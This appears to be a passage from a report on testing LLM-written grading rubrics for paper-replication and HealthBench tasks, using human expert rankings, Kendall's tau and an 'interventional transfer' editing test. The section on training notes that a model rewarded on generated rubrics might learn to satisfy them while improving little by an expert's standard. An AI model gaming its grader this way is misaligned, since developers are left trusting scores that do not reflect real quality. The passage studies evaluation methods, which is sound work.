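Most real submissions fall between the extremes, where nobody knows the correct score, but experts can still say which of two attempts is better. Falck and colleagues used such comparisons to test the rubrics that a language model wrote for Replica. They paid 20 people who had or were working towards a PhD at least £150 per task to rank attempts without knowing which model had made them, and collected 117 rankings across two studies.

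In the larger study, 19 people produced 76 rankings, each covering six attempts at one of ten tasks. Falck and colleagues compared these rankings with those from two GPT-5.5 judges. One judge had a separate rubric for each task, and the other had the same general instructions for every task.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

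Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 when the rankings agree on half of the pairs. Six attempts make 15 pairs, so two rankings that agree on 10 and disagree on 5 have a tau of 5/15, or 0.33. The last column of the table converts each tau into the share of pairs in the same order, assuming no ties.

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
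| Rubric judge and humans | 0.19 | 60% |
| General judge and humans | 0.15 | 58% |
| Two humans | 0.30 | 65% |
| Two runs of the general judge | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two runs of the rubric judge | 0.66 | 83% |

The rubrics hardly improved agreement with humans, raising it from 0.15 to 0.19, or by about a third of a pair out of 15. When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair, the humans agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not a statistically significant majority (p = 0.109).

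The rubrics clearly improved consistency, but that doesn't show the grades were accurate, because both runs of the rubric judge used the same rubric and would share its mistakes.

Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the two judges disagreed, because tasks on which they agree can't show which judge is better. Whenever the judges rank a pair in opposite orders, one of them must disagree with the human, so the low figures for agreement with humans don't represent Replica as a whole. Both judges would probably match humans more often on ordinary tasks.

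A judge could also score higher than the 0.30 between two human experts. Suppose each expert independently puts 77% of pairs in the right order. Two experts would then agree on about 65% of pairs, as they did here, but a perfect judge would agree with each expert on 77%, a tau of about 0.55. This is only a rough guide, because real experts may share biases and some pairs are harder than others, but it suggests that the rubric judge, at 0.19, had considerable room for improvement on these tasks.

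In the smaller study, 11 experts made 41 rankings. It used only tasks on which the rubric judge had scored an attempt by Faraday, the agent trained on these rubrics, at least 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) above attempts by Claude and GPT-5.5. The experts ranked Faraday's attempt first 71% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, so they mostly agreed with the judge when it gave Faraday a clear lead. The study didn't include tasks on which the judge put Faraday far behind, so it can't show whether the judge is equally reliable on those.

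A developer can also get a rough ranking without experts by saving an attempt at several stages. Starace and colleagues did this with human replicators and with o1. The humans' scores rose slowly and overtook o1's after 24 hours. This is reassuring, because skilled people who keep working should get closer to a replication. But o1's scores hardly changed after the first hour, which Starace and colleagues attribute to its inability to plan improvements. Someone would have to read the later versions to rule out that o1 did useful work the rubrics had no leaves for.

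### Editing a submission to satisfy one rubric

Researchers often compare two rubrics for the same task by grading a set of submissions with both and correlating the scores. A high correlation may only mean that capable agents do well on any sensible rubric. The score agreement that Hong and colleagues found for generated checklists may have the same explanation.

The correlation also depends on which submissions are in the set. Adding an empty repository and an excellent replication would raise almost any correlation, because both rubrics would score the first very low and the second very high. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* found that the correlation between generated and expert rubrics for health questions changed depending on which models' answers were graded.

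The study proposes a more direct test, interventional transfer. A model edits a response so that it passes every criterion in one rubric, changing as little else as possible. A judge then grades the edited response with the other rubric:

transfer = (criteria passed after − criteria passed before) ÷ criteria failed before

Suppose a response passes 6 of the 10 criteria in an expert's rubric. A model edits it to satisfy a generated rubric, and it now passes 7 of the expert's 10. The response now passes one of the four criteria it had failed, so the transfer is (7 − 6) ÷ 4, or 1/4. If the edit had also made the response fail a criterion it had passed before, the transfer would have been zero.

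The test also works in the other direction. The model edits the response to fail every criterion in one rubric, and the researchers count how many criteria in the other rubric change from pass to fail. If the response passed 6 expert criteria before the edit and passes only 2 of them after it, the transfer is 4/6, or 67%.

#### Results on HealthBench

The researchers ran the test on 105 questions from HealthBench. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the answers and made the edits, and three other models wrote rubrics to compare with the physicians'.

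When an edit made an answer fail a generated rubric, the answer also failed between 55% and 70% of the expert criteria it had been passing. Edits that made an answer pass a generated rubric had much less effect. Answers edited to pass every criterion in Opus 5's rubrics also passed 11% of the expert criteria they had been failing. For the rubrics by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, the gain was not significantly different from zero.

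Part of this difference may come from the size of the edits. Edits meant to fail a generated rubric cut answers to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer that loses more than half its text will probably do worse on any rubric. Edits meant to pass a generated rubric changed far fewer words.

But the researchers found a similar pattern when they edited answers to pass or fail one criterion at a time, and the edits meant to fail a criterion shortened answers by only about 8%. Making an answer fail a generated criterion it had passed left the expert criteria unaffected in 47% to 57% of cases, while making it pass one it had failed left them unaffected in 82% to 87%. The generated rubrics therefore overlapped with the experts' much more on what the answers already did well than on what they lacked. The gap between the two kinds of edit didn't appear in answers from Claude Sonnet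 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

#### What this means for training

Training rewards a model for passing criteria that it currently fails, and edits in that direction transferred badly. A generated rubric could therefore help detect when a new version of an agent has got worse, but be a poor training target. A model might learn to satisfy it while improving very little by an expert's standard.

Editing one answer differs from training, though, because training changes how a model approaches many tasks. The study cites earlier work in which models trained on generated rubrics also scored higher on expert rubrics. Experts' preference for Faraday's attempts in the smaller Replica study also supports this, but only for tasks on which the rubric judge had already given Faraday a clear lead.

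The method is untested on replication, where the results could be quite different because a paper states much of what a replication must include. A generated rubric may therefore be more likely to require the same missing pieces as an expert's. A researcher could test this by having a coding agent edit PaperBench submissions to pass a generated checklist, then grading the edited submissions with the author-checked rubrics. Restricting the test to code-development leaves would avoid rerunning the experiments.

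Low transfer in such a test could mean that the generated checklist is wrong or that the author-checked rubric has a gap. To tell which, a person would need to compare the paper with some of the edits that had no effect.
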